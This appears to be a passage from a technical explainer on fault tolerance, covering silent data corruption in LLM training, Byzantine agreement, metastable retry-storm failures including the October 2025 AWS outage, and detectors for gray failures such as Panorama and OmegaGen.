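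Engineers usually watch a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors during training. In one ByteDance case, the loss jumped at different points in six of ten runs started from the same saved state. But the loss can also look normal while corruption alters the model. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that on faulty machines the loss stayed similar while the model's internal values drifted from the correct ones.

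Xia and colleagues injected errors into small language models to see which did lasting damage. Errors in the values that determine how strongly each word influences the others did the most persistent damage, though they barely changed the loss at the time. Errors elsewhere in the forward calculation caused larger jumps in the loss that mostly faded as training continued.

The test was much harsher than normal operation, corrupting 100,000 values at a time in 1 percent of training steps and flipping four bits in each value. Real errors also don't follow one simple pattern. In a detailed GPU simulation, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors.

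If quiet errors do the most lasting damage, watching for sudden changes in training won't be enough. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, use a method that detects suspicious model updates and repeats the latest training step. The method worked for models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, but it is designed to catch errors that noticeably disturb an update.

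### Checksums and repeated calculations

Many systems compute a checksum where data is created and check the data against it where the data is used. This end-to-end check covers every disk, cable and program in between, including any that nobody suspected of being faulty. It is a compromise between trusting every component and running a Byzantine agreement protocol.

Checksums work well for stored data. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a 41-month study of 1.53 million disk drives that found more than 400,000 cases in which data didn't match its checksum. If the system has a good copy elsewhere, it can repair the damage.

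Some calculations have an equivalent of a checksum. AI training consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. If C is the product of A and B, the sum of each row of C can also be calculated another way, by adding up the rows of B first and then multiplying by A:

(A × B) × 1 = A × (B × 1)

where 1 is a column of ones. For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by those sums also gives 41 and 93. If a chip returned 23 instead of 22, the first row would add up to 42 and reveal the error. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications, while the check takes only about n².

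Rounding makes this harder because training often uses 16-bit numbers, whose rounding errors can be larger than the errors caused by a bad chip. Aegis, the system that Lei and colleagues built, calculates the sums with 32-bit numbers. When a result looks suspicious, Aegis repeats part of the calculation while the GPU would otherwise be idle and compares the results bit by bit. Training also does some calculations twice to save memory, and Aegis compares those results too, since they should be identical.

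Aegis checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications in ByteDance's training, which helped keep the slowdown to 0.86 percent. In a test on eight machines known to be faulty, it detected silent corruption on all eight, while the manufacturer's diagnostic tests caught two. The comparison is biased toward Aegis because these machines had passed a round of offline tests before entering service. In production, other checks found one faulty GPU that Aegis had missed because the errors occurred in a part of the program it didn't cover.

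Repeating a calculation on the same chip can miss an error, because the chip might make the same mistake twice. Mitra and colleagues think this isn't a major concern, because a complex chip's internal state changes between runs. None of the faulty GPUs that Lei and colleagues studied at ByteDance failed every time, which supports this view. But chips do sometimes repeat a mistake, as in Google's encryption case.

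### What agreement leaves unsolved

Byzantine agreement ensures that correct replicas act on the same input, but that input may be wrong. Lamport and colleagues point out that if a faulty sensor supplies a meaningless value, all the processors will agree on it, so protecting against bad input requires several sensors.

Agreement can also mask a faulty replica without identifying it. A PBFT client accepts a result once f + 1 replicas return it, so it can ignore a replica that disagrees. As with crashes, the faulty replica may then go unnoticed until another one fails.

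Even an investigation may not show which component is at fault. In the three-generals problem, Lieutenant 1 knows somebody is lying but can't tell who. Signatures can expose a component that signs two conflicting messages, but not one that sends everyone the same wrong value. To improve speed, *Authenticated Byzantine Fault Tolerance Without Public-Key Cryptography* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) replaces most signatures with codes based on secrets shared by pairs of machines. The receiver can check such a code but can't use it to prove to a third machine who sent the message, because the receiver could have produced the code too.

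Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* describes a later version of the protocol that restarts every replica from time to time, whether or not it seems faulty. Restarting can remove an intruder, but it won't repair a faulty chip. After Lei and colleagues restarted a machine with a faulty GPU, it passed all its offline tests, but the corruption returned a month later.

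To find the bad chip, Zheng and colleagues run the same training steps on two groups of machines and compare the results at the points where one set of machines passes data to the next. Once they know which group of GPUs produced a different result, they replay the step on that group and on healthy machines, and look for the first value that differs. Healthy machines must produce results that match to the last bit, so the engineers had to make additions run in a fixed order and remove other sources of variation. The method has resolved 40 incidents at ByteDance, and training can usually resume within an hour.

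Agreement also does little about a replica that answers correctly but slowly. PBFT's backups replace the primary only when a request exceeds their timeout. If the timeout is 5 seconds and a request normally takes 10 milliseconds, a faulty primary could take 4.9 seconds over each request and keep its position. A slow backup does less harm at first, because the other replicas can form a quorum without it. But if another replica then crashes, every request has to wait for the slow one.

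## Failures that persist after their trigger is gone

The faults in the previous sections usually end when somebody repairs or removes the faulty component. But a brief surge of traffic can leave a service overloaded for hours after traffic returns to a load it previously handled comfortably. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls this a metastable failure. The trigger is the temporary event that starts it, and the sustaining effect is the feedback loop that keeps it going.

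In their framework, a service can be in one of three states:

- **Stable:** the load is low enough that the service recovers by itself from a temporary overload.
- **Vulnerable:** the service copes with its load, but a large enough trigger can push it into an overload that it can't leave.
- **Metastable failure:** the service stays overloaded, and its goodput, the rate at which it completes useful work, is very low.

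Operators usually run their services in the vulnerable state on purpose, because it makes better use of the hardware. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, which holds copies of popular data, answers 90 percent of requests, the service can take 3,000 a second. But if the cache loses its contents at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Requests then time out before the application can put the answers back in the cache, so the cache stays empty and the database stays overloaded.

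### A retry storm in numbers

Retries are the most familiar sustaining effect. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues illustrate this with a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Each client gives up on a request after a fixed timeout and retries once.

1. Another program interferes with the service, and its capacity drops to 600 requests a second.
2. The queue grows by 100 requests a second, so each new request waits longer than the one before.
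3. Once the wait exceeds the timeout, every request fails and every client retries. The load doubles to 1,400.
4. The interference ends and capacity returns to 1,000. The load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and clients keep retrying.

The server is now completing 1,000 requests a second, but the clients have stopped waiting for the answers, so its goodput is zero. *Metastability and Distributed Systems* (Brooker, 2021) calls this condition "Up, but down".

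The storm depends on the server working on requests that clients have abandoned. If the server could instead reject excess requests immediately, without using any capacity, only some requests would fail. The load would level off at about 965 requests a second during the interference, and the service would recover as soon as its capacity returned.

The same assumptions show which loads are vulnerable. Let C be the service's normal capacity, L its normal load and r the number of retries that each client makes. If every attempt fails, the server receives L × (1 + r) attempts a second. The overload can't outlast its trigger if this is less than C, so the service is stable when

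L < C / (1 + r)

With one retry and a capacity of 1,000, the threshold is 500. At a load of 1,000 or more, the service is overloaded even without a trigger. The vulnerable range therefore runs from half of capacity to full capacity, which includes a load of 700.

| Retries per request | Vulnerable range (requests a second) |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | 500 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 333 to 1,000 |
| 4 | 200 to 1,000 |

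Huang, Magnusson and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the threshold is C divided by the largest factor by which the feedback loop can increase the load, and divided again by the largest factor by which it can reduce the capacity. If overload also halved the service's capacity in the example, the threshold would fall from 500 to 250.

To end the storm, operators have to reduce the load below the threshold, not just back to normal. Charapko (2024) illustrates this with a similar service that has a normal load of 750 requests a second and a stable region up to 500. If operators cut the load to 450, the server receives at most 900 attempts a second and its queue shrinks by at least 100 a second. When the wait falls below the timeout, the retries stop, and operators can restore the rest of the traffic.

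### Metastable failures in public incident reports

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports for metastable failures and found 21, including four each at AWS, Google and Azure. They added one from Twitter, where some of the researchers worked. Retries sustained 11 of the 21 public cases. Engineers' mistakes and undiscovered bugs accounted for about 45 percent of the triggers, and load spikes contributed to about 35 percent of the incidents.

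About 3 percent of the reports described a metastable failure, but the share was higher among the worst outages. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable failures. That fraction comes from a small sample and depends on judgment, because public reports often leave out details. In several of the 21 cases, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues considered a sustaining effect plausible but couldn't confirm it.

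In the Twitter case, the loop reduced capacity instead of adding load. During a load test, requests piled up in a core service and filled its memory. The service then spent more time on garbage collection (freeing memory that a program no longer needs) and less on requests, so more of them piled up. The share of successful requests was still falling when operators had cut the load to more than 20 percent below its level shortly before the peak. It stopped falling only after they had shed enough load, and it stayed below the service's target until they restarted the service.

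Engineers who don't recognize the loop can make it stronger. During a 2014 outage of AWS's SimpleDB database, storage servers overloaded a locking service with retries and then gave up. Engineers later decided that the servers should keep retrying. At the music service Spotify, engineers responded to a retry storm by adding detailed logging of failed requests, which added work to every retry in the next storm.

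Huang, Magnusson and colleagues also induced retry storms in a three-machine MongoDB database by temporarily cutting the main machine's processor time. Clients waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times.

| Requests a second before the trigger | Cut in processor time | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,200 | 78% | 10 s | Recovered |
| 6,200 | 80% | 10 s | Didn't recover |
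| 6,200 | 80% | 9 s | Recovered |
| 4,200 | 80% | 10 s | Recovered |

In the run that didn't recover, clients made up to 20,000 attempts a second, but only about 600 succeeded. The test continued for several minutes after the trigger with no improvement. One second made the difference between a brief slowdown and a lasting failure, which suggests that a monitor that catches the trigger quickly can sometimes prevent the failure. Vulnerability is also a matter of degree, since the database survived some triggers but not another at the same load.

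### Predicting a storm before it happens

Engineers can look for such tipping points by overloading a real service, but each test can take a day or more to set up and run, and there are too many combinations of settings to try. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of tools that narrows the search. A mathematical model screens many combinations in seconds each. A simulator then checks the suspicious ones in minutes, and an emulator on real cloud machines takes hours. Engineers stress-test the actual service only with the settings that look dangerous.

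The mathematical model is a Markov chain, in which the service's probability of moving to another state depends only on its current state. Each state is defined by the number of requests in the queue and the number waiting for a retry. For each state, the model gives the most likely direction of change. Both numbers tend to shrink below a certain point, but above it they tend to grow and stay large.

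In one example, a server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives five. Clients time out after five seconds and retry up to five times. The load rises to 15 requests a second for 10 minutes, then returns to five. The server stays overloaded afterward if its queue can hold 150 requests, but recovers if the queue can hold only 35.

Most of the difference comes from how long requests wait. At 10 requests a second, a request at the back of a queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, long after the client has timed out. At the back of a queue of 35, it waits 3.5 seconds, so answers are still useful even when the queue is full. The longer queue made a permanent overload possible here, even though it looks like a safety margin. Running at half of capacity isn't always safe either. With five retries, the threshold under the simple formula is one sixth of capacity, or about 1.7 requests a second.

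Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) give the mathematical basis for this method in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*. A simple queue without retries tends to empty if requests arrive more slowly than the server handles them, and tends to fill up if they arrive faster. With retries, the same queue can do either, depending on its starting state. They call a system metastable if it has at least two states it tends to settle in and takes far longer to move between them than to reach one of them from any other state.

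By this definition, the failure will eventually end, because random variation will empty even a full queue, but this can take a very long time. For one model of two connected servers, based on an industrial service, the estimated settling time was 10 million seconds, or nearly four months.

In one example, a server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients time out after nine seconds and retry up to three times. A surge to 20 requests a second lasts 200 seconds and fills the queue, which is still full 600 seconds after the surge ends. When operators limit arrivals to eight a second, the queue empties quickly.

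Using the simple formula, the operators would have cut the load to 2.5. The formula assumes the worst case, in which every attempt fails, so recovery is certain at that load. In this example, a request at the back of the full queue of 100 waits about 10 seconds, only slightly longer than the timeout, so some attempts still succeed and a much smaller cut is enough. Operators who use the formula in an outage may turn away many more customers than they need to.

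These models replace individual timers with average rates, and the simple version gave noticeably wrong predictions until Alvaro and colleagues adjusted it to match simulations. After the surge in the earlier example, the emulator had a 20 percent higher share of retries than the simulator, and Isaacs and colleagues were still investigating why.

### When each component's repair harms another

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that all this work describes the symptoms of metastable failure, mainly overload, and not its cause. They attribute these failures to a cycle of components in which each component's attempt to stabilize itself destabilizes the next.

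They give each component a "potential", a number that measures how far the component is from a good state. A component's own actions never increase its potential. For a server, the potential could be the number of queued requests beyond what it can serve in one step. For the clients, it could be the number of unanswered requests above some acceptable level. A system has a metastable fault if its components form a cycle in which each can take an action that raises the next one's potential, or at least fails to lower it when it is already too high.

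They prove that a metastable failure requires such a fault, but a system can have the fault and never fail. Whether it fails depends on the order of events, such as which request the server handles next and when clients retry. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) had already proved that a feedback cycle is necessary but not sufficient. An ordinary queue has a feedback cycle, because requests left over from one round compete with new ones in the next, but it can't get stuck without retries.

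In their simulated retry storm, a server can handle 35 requests per step and clients send 30. The clients resend any request left unanswered for four steps and never stop retrying. The system recovers from a small surge, but after a larger one the number of unanswered requests grows without limit and goodput collapses.

The server has room for only five extra requests per step. If P requests are overdue and clients resend each one every four steps, they add P / 4 retries per step, so more than 20 overdue requests overload the server. The retries lengthen the queue. Because the server handles requests in order of arrival, it spends more and more of its time on repeats of requests it has already answered, which doesn't reduce the clients' backlog.

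The criticism of earlier work is only partly fair. Bronson and colleagues treated the feedback loop, rather than the trigger, as the root cause, and Huang, Magnusson and colleagues based their definitions on that loop. But they defined metastable failure as overload, which excludes some failures that the 2026 account covers.

One such failure occurred at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A cluster manager was supposed to keep a minimum number of servers active. When a server missed its heartbeats, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. After several servers crashed, the rest became so busy that they missed heartbeats too. The manager put these working servers to sleep immediately, but their replacements took longer to start. By the time the replacements were ready, too few servers were active, so the replacements also became overloaded and missed heartbeats.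 The number of active servers kept rising and falling, even after the crashed ones had recovered.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that waits before putting a server to sleep. The delay must be longer than the heartbeat timeout plus the time it takes to wake a server, so that all the replacements start before any old server stops. They proved that this design recovers, assuming, among other things, that servers stop missing heartbeats as soon as enough of them are active. The proof covers a model of the cluster, not the platform's production software.

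### Shedding load, backing off or serving new requests first

Operators used load shedding, such as limiting or dropping requests, in more than half of the incidents that Huang, Magnusson and colleagues studied. It works on many kinds of loop, and operators can use it before they understand the cause, but it turns away customers, and it is hard to know how much load to shed without a model. In the 2026 simulation, stopping all new requests would eventually let the server answer everything outstanding, but the service would be closed to new requests until then.

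Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to change the order of work. One way is exponential backoff, in which clients wait longer after each failed attempt. Suppose 200 requests are overdue. If clients retry every four steps, they add 50 retries per step, and the server receives 80 requests per step with capacity for only 35. Once the interval has doubled repeatedly to 64 steps, the same backlog adds only about three retries per step, so the total falls to 33 and the queue starts to shrink. However, a client may wait a long time before its next attempt, even if the server has recovered.

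They consider it even better for the server to keep retries in a separate queue and handle original requests first. With 30 new requests per step and capacity for 35, the server can clear five older originals each step. Once it has caught up, it answers new requests before they time out, so they cause no more retries. It can then use its spare capacity to clear the remaining retries. In the simulation, this prevents the failure without the delays of backoff.

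This remedy is more convincing for one server than for a large system. The server has to recognize retries, but a request may pass through several services, and one service's retry can look like a new request to the next. A retry may also be the only surviving copy of a request, for instance if the server lost its queue in a restart. Brooker doubts that many systems can prioritize requests, because their services depend on one another in complicated ways or because the business won't accept the ranking. Brooker also warns that rules applied only during an overload make a system's behavior harder to predict.

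A limit on retries is simpler. If each client can retry a request at most twice, retries can at most triple the load. A limit may slightly raise the everyday error rate, which can make teams reluctant to accept it. Brooker points out that a team that looks only at daily error rates will conclude that more retries are better, even though they also make a small outage more likely to become a retry storm.

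### The AWS outage of October 2025

On October 19 and 20, 2025 (Pacific time), an outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region lasted about 14 and a half hours, although engineers fixed the original fault in less than three hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) describes how the failure spread from one service to the next.

| Affected part | Main period of trouble | What prolonged it |
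|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB, a database service | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | An empty address record that the automation couldn't repair |
| Lease manager for physical servers | 11:48 p.m. to 5:28 a.m. | Work that timed out and went back into the queue |
| Network setup for new virtual machines | 6:21 a.m. to 10:36 a.m. | The backlog from the lease manager's failure |
| Network load balancers | 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Failed health checks on healthy equipment |

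The trigger was a timing bug in the software that manages DynamoDB's records in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. One program, the planner, regularly produced plans listing which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the enactor, applied the plans independently. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one and then was unusually delayed. By the time it applied the plan to DynamoDB's main address, another enactor had already applied a much newer one, and the old plan overwrote it. The second enactor then deleted old plans as cleanup, including the one now in use. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the system in a state no enactor could update.

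Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the records at 2:25 a.m. By then, the outage had also affected EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. EC2 has a manager that holds a lease on each physical server and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so the leases had been expiring since the outage began. Virtual machines that were already running weren't affected, but EC2 can't start new ones on a server without a lease.

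When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew the leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that its attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The manager made no progress even though DynamoDB was working again. This closely fits the definition of a metastable failure, with the DynamoDB outage as the trigger and the repeated attempts as the sustaining effect.

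AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied their queues. The manager had leases on all the servers again by 5:28 a.m., three hours after the trigger ended.

The recovery then overloaded the system that sends network settings to new virtual machines, creating a large backlog, so some new machines started without a working network connection. This seems to have been an ordinary backlog and not a metastable failure, because nothing in AWS's account suggests that the delayed work generated more work. Part of the remaining outage was deliberate, since engineers kept limits on requests until the systems were stable. EC2 fully recovered at 1:50 p.m.

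### Health checks that removed healthy machines

The health checks meant to protect the load balancers caused them to fail. The health-check system put new virtual machines into service before they had received their network settings. Checks then alternated between failing and passing, even when the load balancer and the machines behind it were healthy. The system removed equipment from DNS when a check failed and restored it when a later check passed.

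The constant changes overloaded the health-check system, which delayed its checks and triggered automatic failover between groups of data centers. The failover removed more working capacity, and customers got connection errors where the remaining equipment couldn't carry the load. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off automatic failover. All the healthy equipment came back into service, and the errors stopped.

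This was the opposite of a gray failure. The observer reported a fault in healthy equipment, and the reactor then caused a real one. Fault-tolerant systems are supposed to make such false alarms harmless, but they can do so only if the reactor removes a small share of capacity. When many checks fail at once, a problem with the checks or the network is often more likely than many machines failing together.

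The health-check failures also led to the termination of machines used by Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs on demand, while EC2 was still having trouble starting replacements. Haken described this danger when advising operators not to let deep health checks trigger replacement.

The health checks may have formed a feedback loop of their own, because failed checks added load to the checking system and the load disrupted more checks. The evidence doesn't show whether the loop could have sustained itself, because engineers disabled failover an hour before the network delays ended.

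AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the timing bug. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, to test the lease manager's recovery process, and to slow incoming work to its network-setup system when the queue grows. Fixing the bug removes one trigger, and the other changes are likely to help with triggers nobody has anticipated.

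### How metastable and gray failures combine

Whether a failure is gray depends on who notices it, not on what keeps it going, so a gray failure need not be metastable. A core switch that silently drops packets causes a gray failure, but it isn't metastable because it ends when technicians replace the switch. The collapse of AWS's lease manager was metastable but not gray in any lasting sense, because customers got explicit errors and engineers knew something was wrong.

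The same outage included a gray failure without a feedback loop. AWS's Support Center, where customers report problems, moved to another region as designed. It relied on a system that supplies account information, and it could bypass that system if requests to it failed. The requests succeeded but returned invalid answers, so the Support Center kept using the system and locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

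A gray failure can trigger a metastable failure. If a slow network card cuts a service's capacity and no monitor detects it, the trigger lasts longer, and the MongoDB experiment shows how much even one second can matter. The combination is also confusing to diagnose because the overload continues after engineers replace the card, so they may conclude that they replaced the wrong part.

A metastable failure can also be gray if the monitor measures the wrong thing. In the retry storm, the server runs at full speed and completes 1,000 requests a second, more than on a normal day. It may still send heartbeats and pass a health check that runs on separate threads. A monitor that counts completed requests would report the server as healthy. To detect the failure, the monitor would have to count only the answers that reach clients before they give up, which the server can't measure without information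 from the clients.

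## Detecting failure from the users' side

In most gray failures, including retry storms, clients can detect that their requests are failing even if the server's monitor reports it as healthy. A program that calls a component can check whether the call worked, how long it took and whether the answer made sense. During the ZooKeeper hang at PagerDuty, followers that asked the leader for a copy of its data got errors. Cassandra, a database that relied on ZooKeeper, had so many requests time out that its own work piled up.

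Callers often handle such errors without reporting them. In ZooKeeper, for example, a follower that receives data from the leader with the wrong signature writes a warning in its own log and closes the connection. Engineers usually compare such logs only after an incident, so Huang and colleagues built Panorama (2018), a system that collects callers' evidence while the programs are running.

### How Panorama collects reports

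Panorama includes a tool that alters a program's code before it runs.

1. The tool finds the places where one process or thread calls another. Developers have to mark some of these by hand.
2. At each place, it identifies the caller and the component being called.
3. It finds the code that runs when the call fails or the answer is unacceptable, for example because a field is missing. There it adds an instruction to report the called component as unhealthy. The report is more severe if the error makes the caller shut down.
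4. It also adds reports of successful calls, and merges those that are close together so that they don't slow the program.

Each report names the caller, the called component and the operation. The tool does not report ambiguous evidence. For example, if a program raises an error when a + b is over 100, and only a came from the other component, the tool adds no report. The error may have been caused by b.

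Developers had to add between 16 and 65 annotations per system. The file system HDFS needed the most, and adding them took one researcher about a day and a half. Huang and colleagues had first tried to extract the same evidence from logs, but every system wrote its logs differently and much of the information was missing.

### Requests that wait in a queue

A call can succeed even when the component that should process the request has failed. In another ZooKeeper incident, a corrupted packet gave the leader a wrong length for a piece of text. The leader tried to reserve far too much memory, and the thread that began processing each request stopped. Heartbeats continued. An early version of Panorama also reported no failure, because the thread that handed over the requests only put them in a queue and would have met an error only when the queue was full. By default, the queue could hold more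 than two billion requests.

Panorama now reports such a call as "pending". If the answer arrives, it then reports the component as "healthy". If the caller's wait times out, or if too many pending reports build up, Panorama treats the component as unhealthy. The tool also adds a pending report before any call that may block for a long time, because a stuck caller never reaches the code that would report the problem. Where the tool can't find the point at which a request completes, it adds no pending report, so it can still miss some of these failures.

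### From reports to a verdict

Each machine runs a Panorama process that stores reports and exchanges them with other machines whose programs use the same components. Old reports expire. If Panorama relied only on the latest report, a component with intermittent errors would often pass as healthy. If a single bad report were enough, one faulty caller could condemn a healthy component. Panorama therefore works in three steps:

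1. It groups the reports about a component by caller and operation.
2. In each group, it starts with the newest report and looks back a limited distance. The result is "unhealthy" if the newest report is bad or if good reports are not a strict majority.
3. For each operation, it takes a majority vote among the callers.

Judging each type of operation separately prevents successful reads from hiding failed writes. In a test with a fault that mainly affected writes, a client that did both reads and writes had a mix of successes and timeouts, but Panorama's verdict stayed "unhealthy" throughout.

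The vote among callers protects against faulty callers, but it can also hide the kind of fault that Panorama is meant to find. If a leader with four followers fails only one of them, the other three outvote it, even though that one follower is enough to make this a gray failure by the 2017 definition.

Huang and colleagues reproduced 15 gray failures from production in ZooKeeper, Cassandra, HDFS and the database HBase. Panorama detected all of them in 0.2 to 7 seconds. Three other detectors, including the systems' own, caught only one within five minutes. That one took 86 seconds, and by then the partial fault had become a complete failure. All 15 had caused severe disruption, so the test doesn't show how well Panorama detects milder faults.

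Panorama produced 797,219 verdicts in 25 hours of normal operation with ZooKeeper. Only 705 were "unhealthy", all in the first 22 seconds, while the system was starting up. This is a good result, but the cluster was too small to show how often rare false alarms would occur across thousands of machines. Panorama slowed the four systems by less than 3 percent, compared with up to 18 percent when reports were not merged and batched.

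### Probes that imitate users

Panorama has no evidence about a component that is receiving no requests. Operators can fill this gap with probes, which are artificial requests sent at regular intervals.

*Pingmesh* (Guo, Yuan et al., 2015) describes a system that ran on every server in Microsoft's data centers. Each server opened ordinary network connections to others and recorded how long they took. If 100,000 servers all probed one another, each round would require about 10 billion connections. Instead, each server probed the others in its rack and one server in every other rack. With 40 servers to a rack, that is 39 + 2,499, or 2,538 servers.

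Pingmesh infers packet loss from the connection times. A server that gets no answer to its first packet tries again after 3 seconds, and once more 6 seconds later. The estimated loss rate is therefore

(connections that took about 3 s + connections that took about 9 s) / all successful connections

The packet drop rate was normally between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Pingmesh raised an alarm if the rate exceeded 1 in 1,000 or if the 99th-percentile latency exceeded 5 milliseconds.

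The probes revealed faults that the switches didn't report. Some switches had "black holes", which dropped every packet between certain pairs of addresses, so server A couldn't reach B but could reach C and D. Restarting the switch fixed this. In another incident, a switch in the top layer began dropping packets at random, and the loss rate across a data center rose to about 1 in 500. Krebs and colleagues cite such faults as a reason not to rely on switches' own packet counters.

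Probes can miss a fault if they don't closely resemble real traffic. At Microsoft, a configuration error reduced the amount of data a server could send before it had to wait for an acknowledgment. Some long-distance transfers then took several hundred milliseconds longer. Pingmesh didn't detect the problem because each of its probes fit in a single packet.

Storage probes can cover more of what users do. *Live Forensics for Distributed Storage Systems* (2019) describes Kaleidoscope, whose probes create, read, write and delete files. But these probes use their own files, so they may miss a fault that affects only one customer's data.

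### Checks inside the process

Some failures take a long time to affect any caller, such as when a background task that cleans up old data stops. Failures may also require particular conditions. Of the 100 partial failures that Lou and colleagues studied, 71 occurred only with a certain input, a certain environment or a fault in another process. A health check that always sends the same simple request is unlikely to trigger them.

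Lou and colleagues therefore built OmegaGen, a tool that creates checks from a program's own code:

1. It finds the loops that keep running while the server is up, and the functions they call.
2. From these it keeps the operations most likely to fail in production, such as writing to a disk or waiting for a lock. It drops operations such as sorting, which developers can test before release.
3. It packages what is left into a "watchdog" that runs beside the main code in the same process. It also adds code that gives the watchdog the program's current data.
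4. The watchdog regularly repeats the operations and raises an alarm if one fails or takes too long. It can then run the check again to see if the problem persists.

A watchdog could corrupt the program's real files by writing to them, so it writes to a test file in the same directory, where it is likely to encounter the same disk faults.

Lou and colleagues tested the watchdogs and four simpler detectors on 22 real failures in six systems.

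| Detector | Evidence | Failures caught | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmegaGen watchdogs | Repeated internal operations | 20 | 1.2% (0.07% with a second check) |
| Signals | Logs and performance measures | 11 | 9.6% |
| Resources | Memory, disk and thread use | 9 | 6.3% |
| Client | Responses that clients receive | 7 | Not measured |
| Probe | Artificial requests to internal functions | 3 | 0% |

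The client detector was modeled on Panorama but monitored only clients' responses, while Panorama also collects reports from threads within a process. The comparison therefore understates what Panorama could do. It does show that many failures are hard to detect from clients alone.

OmegaGen's watchdogs missed two failures, and simpler detectors caught both. In one, a cluster manager kept assigning a new application to a machine whose network address it couldn't look up. OmegaGen hadn't classed the faulty operation as likely to fail because it mainly built a data structure. The client detector caught the problem in about seven seconds.

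The watchdogs were better at locating faults. In 11 of the 20 failures they caught, they identified the exact faulty instruction. One also found the second locking mistake in ZooKeeper. However, the watchdogs reduced throughput by 5 to 6.6 percent. Eight of the 20 detections also depended on rules written for a particular system, so the default rules alone would probably catch fewer failures.

In general, these watchdogs can't detect wrong answers that raise no error, which made up 15 of the 100 failures in the study. Developers' tests often state what a correct result looks like. *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (Lou, Parikesit and colleagues, 2025) turns such tests into checks that run in production. These checks caught 15 of 20 reproduced silent failures. The method works only if somebody has written a test for the relevant behavior.

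### Comparing servers with one another

Operators can also compare servers that do the same work, much as they compare disks or GPUs, and look for one with far more errors than the rest. AWS's *Detecting gray failures with outlier detection in Amazon CloudWatch Contributor Insights* gives the example of 50 servers behind a load balancer, one of which has a faulty disk and fails every request but still passes its health checks. The fleet is 98 percent available, and that figure doesn't show that a single server is responsible.

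AWS suggests an alarm that goes off when one server accounts for at least 70 percent of all errors, and notes that other fleets may need a different threshold. If the faulty server fails every request and each of the other 49 fails a fraction e, the faulty server's share is

1 / (1 + 49e)

The share is 95 percent when e = 0.1 percent, which triggers the alarm, but 67 percent when e = 1 percent, which does not. If two servers fail equally badly, neither can account for more than half of the errors, so this rule can't detect them. On a quiet night, a single error from a healthy server could be 100 percent of the total.

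AWS's load balancers avoid some of these problems with a built-in method that compares error rates instead of shares. AWS's *Improving availability with Application Load Balancer automatic target weights* describes a case in which 4 of 12 servers were faulty and about 200,000 of 800,000 requests failed. When the operators turned on the automatic response, errors fell by 96 percent. The load balancer rechecks error rates every five seconds. According to AWS's *Edit target group attributes for your Application Load Balancer*, it compares them independently of health checks, so a server can pass its health checks and still count as an outlier.

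This method detects only connection failures and responses marked as server errors, so it misses slow or wrong responses. It may also miss faults on servers that receive fewer than two requests a second, and it can't find outliers when most servers are failing.

The same comparison works across availability zones, AWS's groups of data centers. If one zone has far more errors than the others, operators can move traffic away from it. But if every zone depends on a database in one zone and that database fails, errors may rise everywhere, so that no zone stands out. AWS's *Summary* of its methods recommends a separate alarm for such shared resources.

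### Ten bad servers among ten thousand

At the error rates of Guard, Amazon's detector for slow training machines, most flagged machines would be healthy. The same can be true of a much more accurate detector when failures are rare. If 10 of 10,000 servers are failing, a detector that catches 95 percent of failing servers and wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy ones would flag about 100 healthy servers and only 9 or 10 failing ones.

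| | Failing | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 99.9 | 109.4 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.6 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged server is failing is 9.5 / 109.4, or about 9 percent. If software automatically removed every flagged server, it would remove about 100 healthy servers along with 10 failing ones. That might be acceptable once, since it removes only 1 percent of capacity. But if the detector runs every minute and wrongly flags different servers each time, the software will soon remove much of the fleet.

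Catching more of the failing servers barely increases the share of flags that are correct. Even if every failing server were caught, only 9 percent of flagged servers would be failing. To make nine out of ten flags correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent.

Requiring a second test is an easier way to reduce false alarms. If the system removes a server only after two tests flag it, and the tests' errors are independent, it will remove about 9 failing servers and 1 healthy one. In practice the errors are rarely independent. A healthy server that looks slow because it is busy will probably still look slow a minute later, so the second test should use different evidence. For example, an operator could combine callers' reports with a check inside the process.

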